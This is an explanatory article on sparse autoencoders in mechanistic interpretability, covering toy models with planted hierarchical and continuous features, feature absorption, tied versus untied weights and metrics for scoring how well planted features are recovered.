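# Toy models with known hierarchical and continuous features for testing sparse autoencoders

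## What a sparse autoencoder does and why researchers plant features to test it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its inner workings. Nobody knows which parts a language model's activity really consists of, so researchers can't check an SAE's answer against the right one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked for a simple number that would tell them whether their autoencoder was working, and found none that satisfied them.

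Toy models avoid the problem. The experimenter invents a set of features, mixes them into synthetic activity, trains an SAE on the mixture and checks whether the SAE recovers the planted features. Hierarchies and continuous variables are both hard for SAEs. In a hierarchy, one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". A continuous variable, such as the orientation of a curve in an image, has no natural division into separate features.

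### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called the activation vector, and passes it on. Each number is the output of one artificial neuron, and most of these numbers don't stand for a single concept. In one small language model, for example, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

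Most SAE research assumes instead that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activation vectors, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. An activation vector a is then roughly a weighted sum:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a unit vector that gives the direction of one feature, each f is a non-negative number that measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. The weights f can depend on the text in arbitrarily complicated ways, but the step from the weights to the activation vector has to be linear. The best-known evidence for this linearity is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen".

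A space with n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct it, and they varied how often each feature was zero. With two dimensions and five features that were always active, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in directions that were no longer at right angles, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, because an active feature makes the features it overlaps look faintly active. But sparse features are seldom active at the same time,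 and a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, can filter out small amounts of noise.

With more features than dimensions, many different weighted sums of feature directions give the same activation vector, so the vector alone doesn't determine which features are active. Sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at a time, can make it possible to identify them. For example, if three features lie in a plane and only one is active at a time, every activation lies on one of three rays, and the ray identifies the feature. Finding both the directions and the weights from data alone is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning. Even when the directions are known, the exact form of the problem of finding sparse weights is NP-hard.

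### The autoencoder

An SAE is a deliberately simple solver for this problem. It has one hidden layer, whose units are its latents. An encoder computes how strongly each latent fires, and a decoder adds up one direction for every latent that does:

f = ReLU(E(a − b) + c)

â = Df + b

Here E and D are the encoder and decoder weight matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and â is the reconstruction of a. Column j of D is the direction that latent j contributes. If the SAE works as intended, the columns of D are the features and f holds their weights. An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation vector has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. They chose this method over stronger dictionary-learning algorithms partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm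 might find features that the language model itself cannot access.

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λS(f)

that is, the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty S with weight λ. Four ways of enforcing sparsity recur in the toy experiments. An L1 SAE uses the sum of the latents' activations as its penalty, which pushes small activations to zero. A TopK SAE, which Gao and colleagues scaled up in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each sample. A BatchTopK SAE, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), applies the limit to a whole batch, so that a complicated sample may use more than k latents and a simple one fewer. A JumpReLU SAE, the proposal of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, zeroes every activation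 below a threshold, leaves the rest unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

That number, averaged over samples, is the L0. The L1 penalty is an imperfect substitute for it because it pulls every activation below its true value. For example, if an SAE with a single latent is trained to reproduce the number 2 under the loss (2 − x)² + x, the loss is lowest at x = 1.5. The other three designs avoid this shrinkage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how a BatchTopK SAE switches to one global threshold after training, so that an input's latents don't depend on the rest of the batch. It then works as a JumpReLU SAE, even though the two are trained differently.

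### Hierarchies, manifolds and feature splitting

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines two features as hierarchical when the child implies the parent. For example, "animal" fires whenever "dog" does, but it can also fire without "dog". To plant such a pair, an experimenter can draw the features' weights at random and then set the child's weight to zero wherever the parent's is zero. The parent and child have separate directions, so a sample with a dog contains both directions added together, and a sample with some other animal contains only the parent's. No sample contains only the child's.

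A continuous variable needs a more general description. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write the activation vector as

a = V₁z₁ + V₂z₂ + V₃z₃ + …

where the columns of each V span a subspace that belongs to one feature and z is a point in that subspace, zero on most samples. If the subspace has one dimension, the feature is an ordinary direction. If it has several and the possible values of z form a curve or a curved surface, the feature is a manifold.

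A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of its free parameters, and its embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that holds it. A circle, (cos θ, sin θ), has one parameter but needs a plane, so its dimensions are 1 and 2. A helix, (cos t, sin t, t), also has one parameter but spans three dimensions, so its dimensions are 1 and 3. To rebuild a manifold exactly, an SAE needs at least as many latents as the embedding dimension, because its decoder can only add up fixed directions. A helix therefore needs at least three latents, even though a single number fixes each point on it.

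Hierarchies and manifolds are rival explanations of what Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting. They trained SAEs of increasing size on the same activations and found that single latents were replaced by several more specific ones as the SAEs grew. The SAE with 512 latents had one that fired on base64, a scheme that encodes data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired more on letters, one fired more on digits, and the third fired on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text.

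The first explanation is that the language model contains a real hierarchy, and a larger SAE has enough latents to represent the child features separately. Chanin and colleagues found an example in an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". The base64 digits also fit this explanation. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single digit in base64 carries information about what comes next, and representing it separately would be useful to the model.

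On the second explanation, the underlying variable is continuous and a larger SAE cuts it into smaller pieces. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, which has no separate parts, and the latents still divided it into arcs, with finer arcs as the number of latents grew. Researchers call this tiling. Bricken and colleagues leaned towards the view that there is a finite set of true features, clustered in groups with similar directions, and that a small dictionary summarises the groups while a larger one represents the individual features. But they saw latents merge as well as split between one dictionary size and the next, which a simple tree does not predict. Both explanations predict that the number of latents will grow, so researchers cannot use that growth to tell which is true, but they do know which is true when they have planted the features.

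### How researchers score recovery

Scoring starts from a table of cosine similarities with a row for each latent and a column for each planted feature. Each cell holds the cosine of the angle between the latent's decoder direction and the feature's direction, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. An early summary of this table comes from Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, written in 2022 by three researchers at the AI safety company. They took each planted feature's highest similarity to any latent and averaged these values to get the mean max cosine similarity. They noted that this score ignores every latent that is not the best match for any feature, so a dictionary full of redundant copies can score as well as a clean one.

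The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is stricter because it pairs latents with planted features one to one. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the greatest total similarity, and the MCC is the average absolute cosine over the pairs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, divide the sum of these cosines by the number of latents or the number of planted features, whichever is smaller. The MCC therefore doesn't penalize an SAE for features it leaves out because it has too few latents, or for extra latents if it has too many.

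A latent can point in the right direction and still fire at the wrong times, so researchers also treat it as a classifier for its feature. Precision (P) is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present. Recall (R) is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), is high only when both precision and recall are high.

Explained variance instead measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. It is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the activations, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Computing it doesn't require knowing the true features, so researchers can also use it on language models. But a high score doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder has found those features. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned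 Sparse Autoencoders* that a network that merely copies its input reconstructs it perfectly but reveals nothing about the features.

Even a sparse solution can go wrong in this way. Chanin and colleagues illustrate this with the features "starts with S", which has direction p, and "short", which has direction q. The word "short" starts with S, so its activation vector is p + q, while any other S-word gives p. Suppose that p and q are at right angles, 10 of 100 samples contain an S-word, and 2 of those 10 are "short". An SAE with two latents can then reconstruct every sample without error in two ways.

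| | Correct dictionary | Wrong dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | p | p |
| Direction of latent 2 | q | (p + q)/√2 |
| Latents that fire on "short" | both | latent 2 only |
| Explained variance | 1 | 1 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.85 |
| Recall of latent 1 for "starts with S" | 1 | 0.8 |
| F1 of latent 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Latent firings per 100 samples | 12 | 10 |

In the wrong dictionary, latent 1 looks like a detector for words that start with S but doesn't activate on one of them, a failure that Chanin and colleagues named absorption. The encoder can easily produce this failure by subtracting the q component from the p component before latent 1's ReLU. The last row is the most troubling because it shows that the wrong dictionary is also the sparser one. An MCC of 0.85 might also seem decent to someone who didn't know that half the dictionary was wrong.

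These scores are less useful for manifolds, because a manifold such as a circle has no single direction for a latent to match. Researchers instead measure how many latents are needed to explain the manifold's variance and which part of the manifold each latent covers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) combines these measurements.

### From random directions to trees and circles

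Elhage and colleagues used synthetic features in 2022 because they had no ground truth for the features of a real network. They asked how a network stores features that the experimenter already knows. In the Conjecture report, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge asked whether a second network could recover the features. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made about five of them active in an average sample. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained an L1 SAE on the sums of the active directions.

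To their slight surprise, the SAE recovered the planted directions almost completely for penalty weights from about 0.03 to 0.3, and for dictionaries from the correct size up to eight times as large. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE still reconstructed its inputs well but recovered the directions poorly. When they trained SAEs on a small language model with 31 million parameters, the diagnostic plots looked so different from the toy ones that they could not tell whether they had found the model's features. Sharkey later wrote that he strongly suspected those SAEs were undertrained.

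The Conjecture data contained no feature that implied another, and every feature was a single direction. Researchers studied continuous variables before hierarchy. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Chris Olah and Josh Batson of the AI company Anthropic spaced many features evenly around a circle. Each sample had a random angle, and only features close to that angle fired. They trained the compressing network of Elhage and colleagues on this data, without an SAE, and reported signs of "emergent discretization", meaning that the network came to represent the continuous circle in separate units. They called the results extremely preliminary and suspected that the finest divisions might be a failure of optimisation.

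Meanwhile, SAEs began to fail on discrete toy models. In March 2024, Evan Anders, Clement Neo and two colleagues reported in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* that their SAEs learned combinations of the true features at every learning rate and penalty they tried. The combinations largely persisted even when 75% of the training examples contained only one true feature each.

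Marks and colleagues, also in 2024, tested a check that could also be used on language models, which is whether two SAEs trained on the same data agree. They planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, with 36 active at once. Latents that both SAEs learned tended to resemble planted features, with a correlation of 0.625. But each SAE also had a cluster of latents, about 5 in some runs and 15 in others, that the other SAE shared and that resembled nothing in the data. Agreement between SAEs is therefore some evidence that a feature is real, but well short of proof.

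In September 2024, Chanin and colleagues planted the earliest parent and child features discussed here, in a set of only four features. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on circles and spheres a year later. By 2026 the set-ups were much larger. SynthSAEBench has 16,384 planted features, most of them arranged in trees. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it as a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails on data made of exact linear directions is unlikely to work on a language model. They concede that success is weaker evidence, since real activations may contain structure that nobody has thought to plant.

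## One parent and one child among four planted features

Chanin and colleagues first noticed absorption in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. They suspected that hierarchy combined with the pressure for sparsity caused it, but nobody can remove a hierarchy from a language model to check. So in October 2024 they tested the idea on synthetic activations in a post called *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*. Their paper contains the same experiment, along with a proof and some repeated runs.

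The toy model had four planted features in a 50-dimensional space. Their directions were random, of length 1, and at right angles to one another. Feature 0 appeared in 25% of samples, and features 1, 2 and 3 appeared in 5% each. Every feature that appeared had a weight of exactly 1, so a sample with only features 0 and 2 was the sum of their directions. An L1 SAE with four latents was trained on 100 million samples, with a penalty weight λ of 0.00003.

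This is about as easy as a test of an SAE can be. The features have orthogonal directions, their strengths don't vary, and the SAE has exactly one latent for each. If it fails, the cause can't be superposition or a shortage of latents.

When the four features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. Each latent's encoder and decoder directions matched one planted feature. Features 0 and 1 still appeared together by chance in about 1.25% of samples, but this did not prevent the SAE from recovering them separately.

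### A child that never fires without its parent

Chanin and colleagues then made a single change, allowing feature 1 to appear only when feature 0 did. This makes feature 0 the parent and feature 1 the child, like "animal" and "dog". The child still appeared in 5% of all samples, and the parent appeared alone in another 20%.

The latents for features 2 and 3 were still perfect, but the other two were not. The post gives these sample firings:

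| Features in the sample | Parent's latent | Child's latent | Latent for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent and child | 0 | 1.42 | 0 |
| Feature 2 only | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The parent's latent fires only on animals that aren't dogs, so it misses one in five of the parent's appearances. The child's latent fires on every dog, but it adds the directions of both features to the reconstruction.

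This is the wrong dictionary from the "starts with S" example, with p now the parent's direction and q the child's. The parent's latent has the correct decoder direction, p, but its encoder direction is proportional to p − q, so it outputs 0 on a sample with both features.

The child's latent has the opposite fault. Its encoder correctly responds only to q, but its decoder direction, scaled to length 1, is (p + q)/√2. To reconstruct p + q, the latent has to fire at √2, or about 1.414, close to the observed 1.42.

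So the latent for "animal" has a wrong encoder, and the other latent has a wrong decoder. Anyone who looked only at decoder directions would think the "animal" latent was perfect.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Since both the correct dictionary and the absorbed one can reconstruct every sample exactly, the squared error can't favour either, and the sparsity penalty decides between them. Features 2 and 3 cost the same in both dictionaries, which leaves only the parent and child to compare:

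| Sample | Share of samples | L1, separate latents | L1, absorption | L0, separate latents | L0, absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 0.05 | 2 | √2 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.271 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The average L1 is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 with separate latents and 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.414 ≈ 0.271 with absorption. Absorption therefore lowers the loss by about 0.029λ for any positive λ. Shrinkage from the L1 penalty doesn't change which dictionary has the lower loss.

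At the penalty Chanin and colleagues used, the difference is less than one part in a million. The SAE still learned the absorbed dictionary because nothing else in the loss opposed it. Weakening the penalty therefore does not, in principle, prevent absorption in a strict hierarchy.

A lower loss at the end doesn't guarantee that training will get there, since there could be a barrier in between. There isn't one here. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, a paper that proposes an extra training penalty against absorption, analyse the intermediate cases. Suppose that the child's latent carries only a fraction δ of the parent's direction, so that its decoder direction is proportional to q + δp. The parent's latent then supplies the remaining 1 − δ, and on a sample with both features the L1 is

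(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This equals 2 when δ is 0, about 1.62 when δ is one half, and √2 when δ is 1. It decreases throughout this range, so gradient descent that starts from the correct dictionary moves towards absorption from the first step. Gradient descent stops at full absorption because the parent's latent is then zero and can't go negative, so nothing could remove the excess if the child's latent carried more of p.

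The argument also holds when the two features have different strengths. If the parent has strength m and the child has strength n, the sparsity penalty is m + n for separate latents and √(m² + n²) for a single latent. The second is always smaller, just as the diagonal of a rectangle is shorter than two adjacent sides combined.

Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result with slightly different numbers. In their proof, the child's decoder column is q + δp without rescaling, so it gets longer as δ grows, and the child's latent always fires at 1. The average L1 is then 0.05 × (2 − δ) + 0.20, which falls from 0.30 to 0.25 rather than to 0.271. Part of that gain comes from the longer column, which lets the latent produce the same output with a smaller activation. The observed activation of 1.42 matches the calculation with columns of length 1. In both versions, the saving is proportional to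 how often the child appears and doesn't depend on how often the parent appears alone.

### Counting latents instead of adding up activations

The sparsity penalty falls by more if it counts active latents instead of measuring the size of their activations. If the parent's latent stops firing on samples with both features, the count on those samples drops from 2 to 1, and the average L0 for the pair falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Shrinking the parent's activation without bringing it to zero doesn't lower the count, because both latents are still active.

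TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but absorption can still lower their reconstruction error. As Jin and colleagues point out, these SAEs limit the number of active latents, so a latent that stays inactive leaves room for another feature.

Chanin and colleagues tested this with a BatchTopK SAE limited to an average of two active latents per sample. They used 12 orthogonal features instead of four, because a limit that is large relative to the size of the SAE stops it from learning the correct features anyway. The parent fired with probability 0.4, the child fired in 60% of the samples that contained the parent, and each of the other ten fired independently with probability 0.15.

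The SAE showed a clear absorption pattern, which the limit on active latents can explain. An average sample contains 10 × 0.15 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 2.14 features, so an SAE with one correct latent per feature would exceed the limit. If the child's latent also represents the parent, the average falls to 1.90, which is within the limit. The limit was therefore slightly too tight for the correct dictionary, and this one run doesn't show what would happen with a looser limit.

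The absence of a minimum penalty is specific to the kind of absorption in the experiment with one parent and one child, where the absorbed dictionary discards no information. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also uses "absorption" for cases where one shared parent direction replaces the latents of several children that are active together. That replacement discards what distinguishes the children, so according to the paper it lowers the total loss only if the penalty per active latent exceeds α²k/(k − 1), where k is the number of active children and α is the length of the part unique to each child.

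### When the parent's strength varies

In the experiments so far, a feature was either absent or present at exactly 1. Features in a language model probably vary in strength with the context, so Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. They ran this variation once for the post and again for the paper:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent (post) | Child's latent (post) | Parent's latent (paper) | Child's latent (paper) |
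|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.14 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.37 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.37 | 0 | 1.26 |

The parent's latent now usually fires when the child is present, but only at about a fifth of its normal strength. If the parent is weak enough, the latent doesn't fire. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

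This happens because the child's latent can't adjust the two features separately. Its decoder direction fixes the ratio between them, and in these samples it fires at nearly the same level whatever the parent's strength, so it always adds nearly the same amount of the parent. In the paper's run, a latent that fires at 1.27 and supplies the child at strength 1 must also supply √(1.27² − 1) ≈ 0.78 of the parent. The parent's own latent adds the missing 0.22 when the parent's true strength is 1.00, and 0.12 when it is 0.90.

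The parent's latent can add to this amount but can't subtract from it, since activations are never negative. If the child's latent supplied the parent's average strength of 1, the reconstruction would contain too much of the parent in about half the samples with both features. A smaller amount avoids most of these errors. In the post's run, when the parent's strength drops by 0.10, its latent's activation drops by the same amount, so the activation should reach zero at a strength of about 0.80. Only about 2% of samples fall below that strength, which is two standard deviations below the average.

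Partial absorption reduces the sum of activations by most of the amount that full absorption does. When both features have strength 1, the paper's activations add up to 1.27 + 0.22 = 1.49, compared with 2 for separate latents and 1.41 for full absorption. But the L0 hardly improves, because both latents are active on nearly all of these samples.

This affects how to measure absorption. If a researcher counts any activation above zero as a detection, the parent's latent has almost perfect recall. If they treat its activation as the strength of the feature, they will conclude that the animal feature is only weakly present in dogs. I expect the second mistake is easy to make, because a weak activation doesn't show that another latent is supplying the rest.

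### A child that sometimes fires without its parent

Strict implication is a strong assumption, so Chanin and colleagues relaxed it. The child now appeared with the parent 95% of the time and on its own the other 5%. They trained one SAE with a weaker penalty, evidently λ = 0.005, and one with a stronger penalty, evidently λ = 0.02. The post describes this step as an increase from 0.005 to 0.02, although its general set-up gives λ as 0.00003.

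| Features in the sample | Parent's latent, λ = 0.005 | Child's latent, λ = 0.005 | Parent's latent, λ = 0.02 | Child's latent, λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 1.00 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Parent and child | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Child only | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.70 |

At the weaker penalty, each latent fires whenever its feature is present, though the parent's latent drops to 0.61 when the child is also present. The formula from *C²R* fits these numbers well. If the child's latent carries 0.38 of the parent's direction, the parent's latent should fire at 0.62 and the child's at 1.07. At the stronger penalty, absorption is complete.

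The penalty matters here because absorption now causes reconstruction error. A latent with the decoder direction (p + q)/√2 can't reproduce q on its own. When it fires at 0.70 on a sample that contains only the child, the reconstruction is roughly half of p plus half of q, and the squared error is about 0.5. Absorption reduces the L1 term by an amount that grows with λ, while this error doesn't grow, so a stronger penalty pushes the SAE further towards absorption.

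Chanin and colleagues also found that, at the stronger penalty, the encoder of the child's latent responded partly to the parent, which they could not explain. The latent's activations suggest a reason. With a mixed decoder direction, the best activation is about 1.41 when both features are present but only 0.71 when the child is alone. An encoder that responded to q alone would give the same value in both cases. To give the higher value when both are present, the encoder has to respond to p as well, and a negative offset can then keep the latent silent when the parent appears without the child.

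The post's conclusion that absorption will happen any time features co-occur is too strong even for its own results, since the independent features co-occurred by chance and the SAE still recovered them. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) provides a more direct counterexample. Its toy model had two features, the second of which appeared in 20% of samples with the first and in 10% of samples without it. An SAE with two latents recovered both features perfectly at a penalty of 0.001. The second feature appeared alone more often than with the first, so a mixed latent would have made frequent errors. The penalty was also lower than in the post's two runs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the firing rates.

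### Ten features in nine dimensions

These features were all orthogonal, which simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out superposition. Chanin and colleagues therefore planted ten features in nine dimensions, as close to orthogonal as they could make them. Every pair still had a cosine similarity of about ±0.1, which they thought was more overlap than a real language model would have. The parent again appeared in 25% of samples and each of the other nine features in 5%, with feature 1 appearing only alongside the parent. They raised the penalty to 0.03, which seemed necessary with features in superposition.

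Again, the parent's latent did not activate when the child was present, and the child's decoder direction mixed the two features. The encoder of the parent's latent also seemed to put a lot of weight on cancelling interference from the eight unrelated features. Absorption can therefore occur with or without superposition.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

In each of these failures, a latent's encoder and decoder point in different directions. To fix this, Chanin and colleagues tried a tied SAE. Its encoder matrix is the transpose of its decoder matrix, so each latent responds to the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction.

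With four orthogonal features and a strict hierarchy, the tied SAE recovered every planted feature. It also recovered all ten features in nine dimensions.

The original form of absorption is impossible in a tied SAE. The parent's latent needs the decoder direction p to reconstruct samples that contain only the parent. Tying makes p its encoder direction too, so the latent responds equally to p and to p + q, where q is the child's direction. To be inactive when the child is present, the latent would need a negative q component in its encoder. Tying would put that component in the decoder as well, which would add negative q to the reconstruction of samples that contain only the parent.

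A tied SAE could still mix the features in another way. If we ignore the learned offsets and keep the decoder columns at length 1, the only tied pairs that reconstruct both kinds of sample exactly are p and q themselves, or the same pair rotated together by up to 45 degrees. At 45 degrees the two directions are (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2. On samples with both features, only the first latent fires, at √2, so the L1 saving is the same as in absorption. But on samples with the parent alone, both latents fire at about 0.71, which raises the L1 from 1 to √2.

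The rotation raises the average L1 from 0.30 to about 0.354 because the parent appears alone four times as often as it appears with the child. The change on samples with both features lowers the average by 0.029, but the change on samples with the parent alone raises it by 0.083. Every smaller rotation also gives an average above 0.30.

The same calculation suggests a limit to the fix. If the child were present in more than about 41% of the parent's appearances, the fully rotated pair would have a lower L1 than the correct pair. The correct pair would then be only a local minimum, though training might still find it. In the post's experiments, the child was present in only 20% of the parent's appearances.

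*Broken Latents*, a follow-up post, offers a more general explanation. A tied SAE can reduce interference between latents only by making their directions more orthogonal, so it is biased towards orthogonal latents. This bias favoured the correct solution because the planted features were orthogonal or nearly so, whereas the absorbed decoder directions, p and (p + q)/√2, have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Tying should therefore help less when the true parent and child directions are similar, but none of these experiments planted such a pair.

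Tying can also make the reconstruction worse. The tied SAE's squared error was zero with four orthogonal features, but not with ten features in nine dimensions. Overlap between features makes some error hard to avoid. For example, a latent whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with another feature will respond at 0.1 when only that other feature is present. An offset of −0.1 removes this response, but also lowers the latent's activation by 0.1 when its own feature is present. An untied SAE has more freedom because it can turn the encoder away from the overlapping features without moving the decoder.

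It is unclear how much of the error came from tying, because the post compares the tied SAE on ten features with the earlier runs on four. The tied SAE also had a higher L1 penalty, which causes some reconstruction error by itself.

Early work on SAEs for language models used tied weights, which fell out of favour after Bricken and colleagues untied the encoder and decoder matrices in 2023. In the discussion under the post, a reader recalled that untying had seemed to help SAEs distinguish similar features. The post's author replied that the main evidence for untying was that the encoder and decoder learned different vectors, and that absorption would produce this same difference. On that reading, some of the apparent benefit of untied weights is actually absorption.

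One reader called untied weights a "weird hack" but said SAEs lose a lot of sparsity on real problems without them, and that the features found with them are mostly interpretable and useful. The author accepted that tied SAEs would be less sparse, but doubted that more sparsity is always better, since a language model may well have features such as "noun" that are active much of the time. Another reader objected that toy models like this one are often too symmetrical and simple for untied weights to show any advantage, which makes tying look better than it is. This seems a fair criticism of the four-feature experiment, where the correct encoder and decoder are identical by construction.

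*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) ties the weights of its SAEs, partly because this can prevent absorption, while acknowledging that it may worsen reconstruction. According to *Broken Latents*, tying works in toy models when the SAE has more latents than there are planted features, but fails when it has fewer. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, and tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B also showed problems that looked like absorption.

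## Autoencoders with more or fewer latents than planted features

In the absorption experiments, the SAE had one latent for every planted feature, which nobody can arrange for a language model. *Broken Latents*, published by the same team in December 2024, therefore uses toy models in which the SAE has more or fewer latents than planted features. The team calls a latent broken if it doesn't match exactly one planted feature, whatever the cause.

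### Spare latents learn combinations

The team began with four orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each feature fired independently of the others in 20% of samples, always at strength 1. They trained an untied SAE with eight latents on this data. Ideally, four latents would match the features and the other four would die, meaning they would never fire.

Only two latents died. Four of the others matched the four features, one was a duplicate, and one had learned features 0 and 1 together. When both features were present, only that last latent fired.

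The sparsity penalty favors the combination latent for the same reason that it favors absorption, because one latent adds √2 to the L1 norm where two would add 2. The two features appear together in 4% of samples, so the combination latent lowers the average L1 from 0.80 to about 0.78 without any reconstruction error.

An SAE with exactly four latents can't make this saving on independent features. To learn the combination, it would have to give up a latent needed for samples with only one feature. In a strict hierarchy, the child never appears alone, so its latent can represent the combination without that loss. With spare latents, an SAE can learn the combination without a hierarchy, even if the features co-occur only by chance.

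The duplicate doesn't increase the L1, because two identical latents that split an activation have the same total as one. But a combination latent for features 2 and 3 instead would have reduced the L1 as much as the first combination latent did, so training hadn't reached the lowest possible loss.

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, had predicted combination latents ten months earlier. He imagined an SAE with three latents and three features, two common and one rare. If the common features appear together often enough, the SAE may use its third latent for their combination and leave out the rare feature. Adding latents might not help, since the common features can appear together in different proportions, and training would favor a separate latent for each proportion.

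Till also used this argument to explain feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had found separate latents for the word "the" in mathematical prose and in physics writing. Till suggested that the language model might have only the features "the", "mathematics" and "physics", which the SAE combined. On this account, splitting can occur without a hierarchy of true features or a continuous variable.

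Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out how far this can go with an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder. Whenever two latents with different directions fire on a data point, one latent pointing directly at that data point can replace them with a lower L1 penalty. With unlimited latents, a lowest-loss solution therefore exists in which each data point uses a single latent. Data points that lie in the same direction from the decoder's offset can share a latent. The four features above have 15 possible combinations, counting single features, so that dictionary would need 15 latents, only four of which would match planted features.

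A tied SAE with eight latents avoided these problems. It learned the four features perfectly and left the other four latents dead. A combination latent improves sparsity only if the single-feature latents switch off, and tying prevents that, as it did with absorption. The tied SAE still recovered every feature when feature 0 was the parent of features 1 and 2.

### Five latents for twenty features

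For the opposite case, the team planted 20 orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and trained SAEs with only five latents. Feature 0 was the strongest, with a strength of 20, and fired least often. From there to feature 19, strength steadily fell to 1 and the firing rate rose to 30%.

Each time a feature appears, an SAE that leaves it out adds the feature's squared strength to its reconstruction error. The team therefore expected the SAE to keep the features with the largest product of firing rate and squared strength. That product peaks at feature 6, and its five highest values belong to features 4 to 8. With independent features, both the tied and the untied SAE recovered exactly those five.

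Next, the team made feature 12 the parent of features 5 and 7, so that it fired whenever either of them did. Feature 12 was too weak to get its own latent. In the tied SAE, the latents for 5 and 7 each contained some of feature 12 and a negative amount of the other child.

It makes sense that the children's latents include part of feature 12, the parent. The parent is always present when a child is, so including some of it reduces the error. But when both children are present, both latents add some of the parent, and the total can be too large. The team thought the negative components compensated for this.

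Those components also keep the two latents orthogonal. If each latent consists of one part of its own child, a parts of the parent and −b parts of the other child, the two are orthogonal when b = a²/2. The team found that the learned latents were all orthogonal to one another. Till had proposed a remedy that penalises non-orthogonal decoder directions, but it would have no effect here because the directions are already orthogonal.

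### Using the activation peaks to repair the latents

The two broken latents could still be identified by their activation histograms, which each had four peaks, while a clean latent's had one. The latent for feature 7, for example, fired strongly when feature 7 was present and weakly when its parent was present without it. In both cases it fired a little less if feature 5 was also present, which produced the four peaks.

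The team turned this into an extra training loss. For each latent, they tracked the highest activation over the last 50 batches and set a threshold τ at 0.7 times that value. Whenever the latent's activation h was at or below the threshold, they added a penalty:

cos²(x − b, w) if h ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the input, b is the decoder's offset and w is the latent's direction. The penalty pushes w to be perpendicular to any input on which the latent fires only weakly. For the latent that tracks feature 7, those inputs include samples with feature 12 but not 7, so the latent loses its component of feature 12. The negative component of feature 5 then no longer compensates for anything.

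The team averaged the penalty over samples and latents and multiplied it by 10,000. They trained the SAE normally for 50 million samples, phased in the penalty and the threshold over the next 50 million, and stopped at 150 million. The five latents again matched features 4 to 8.

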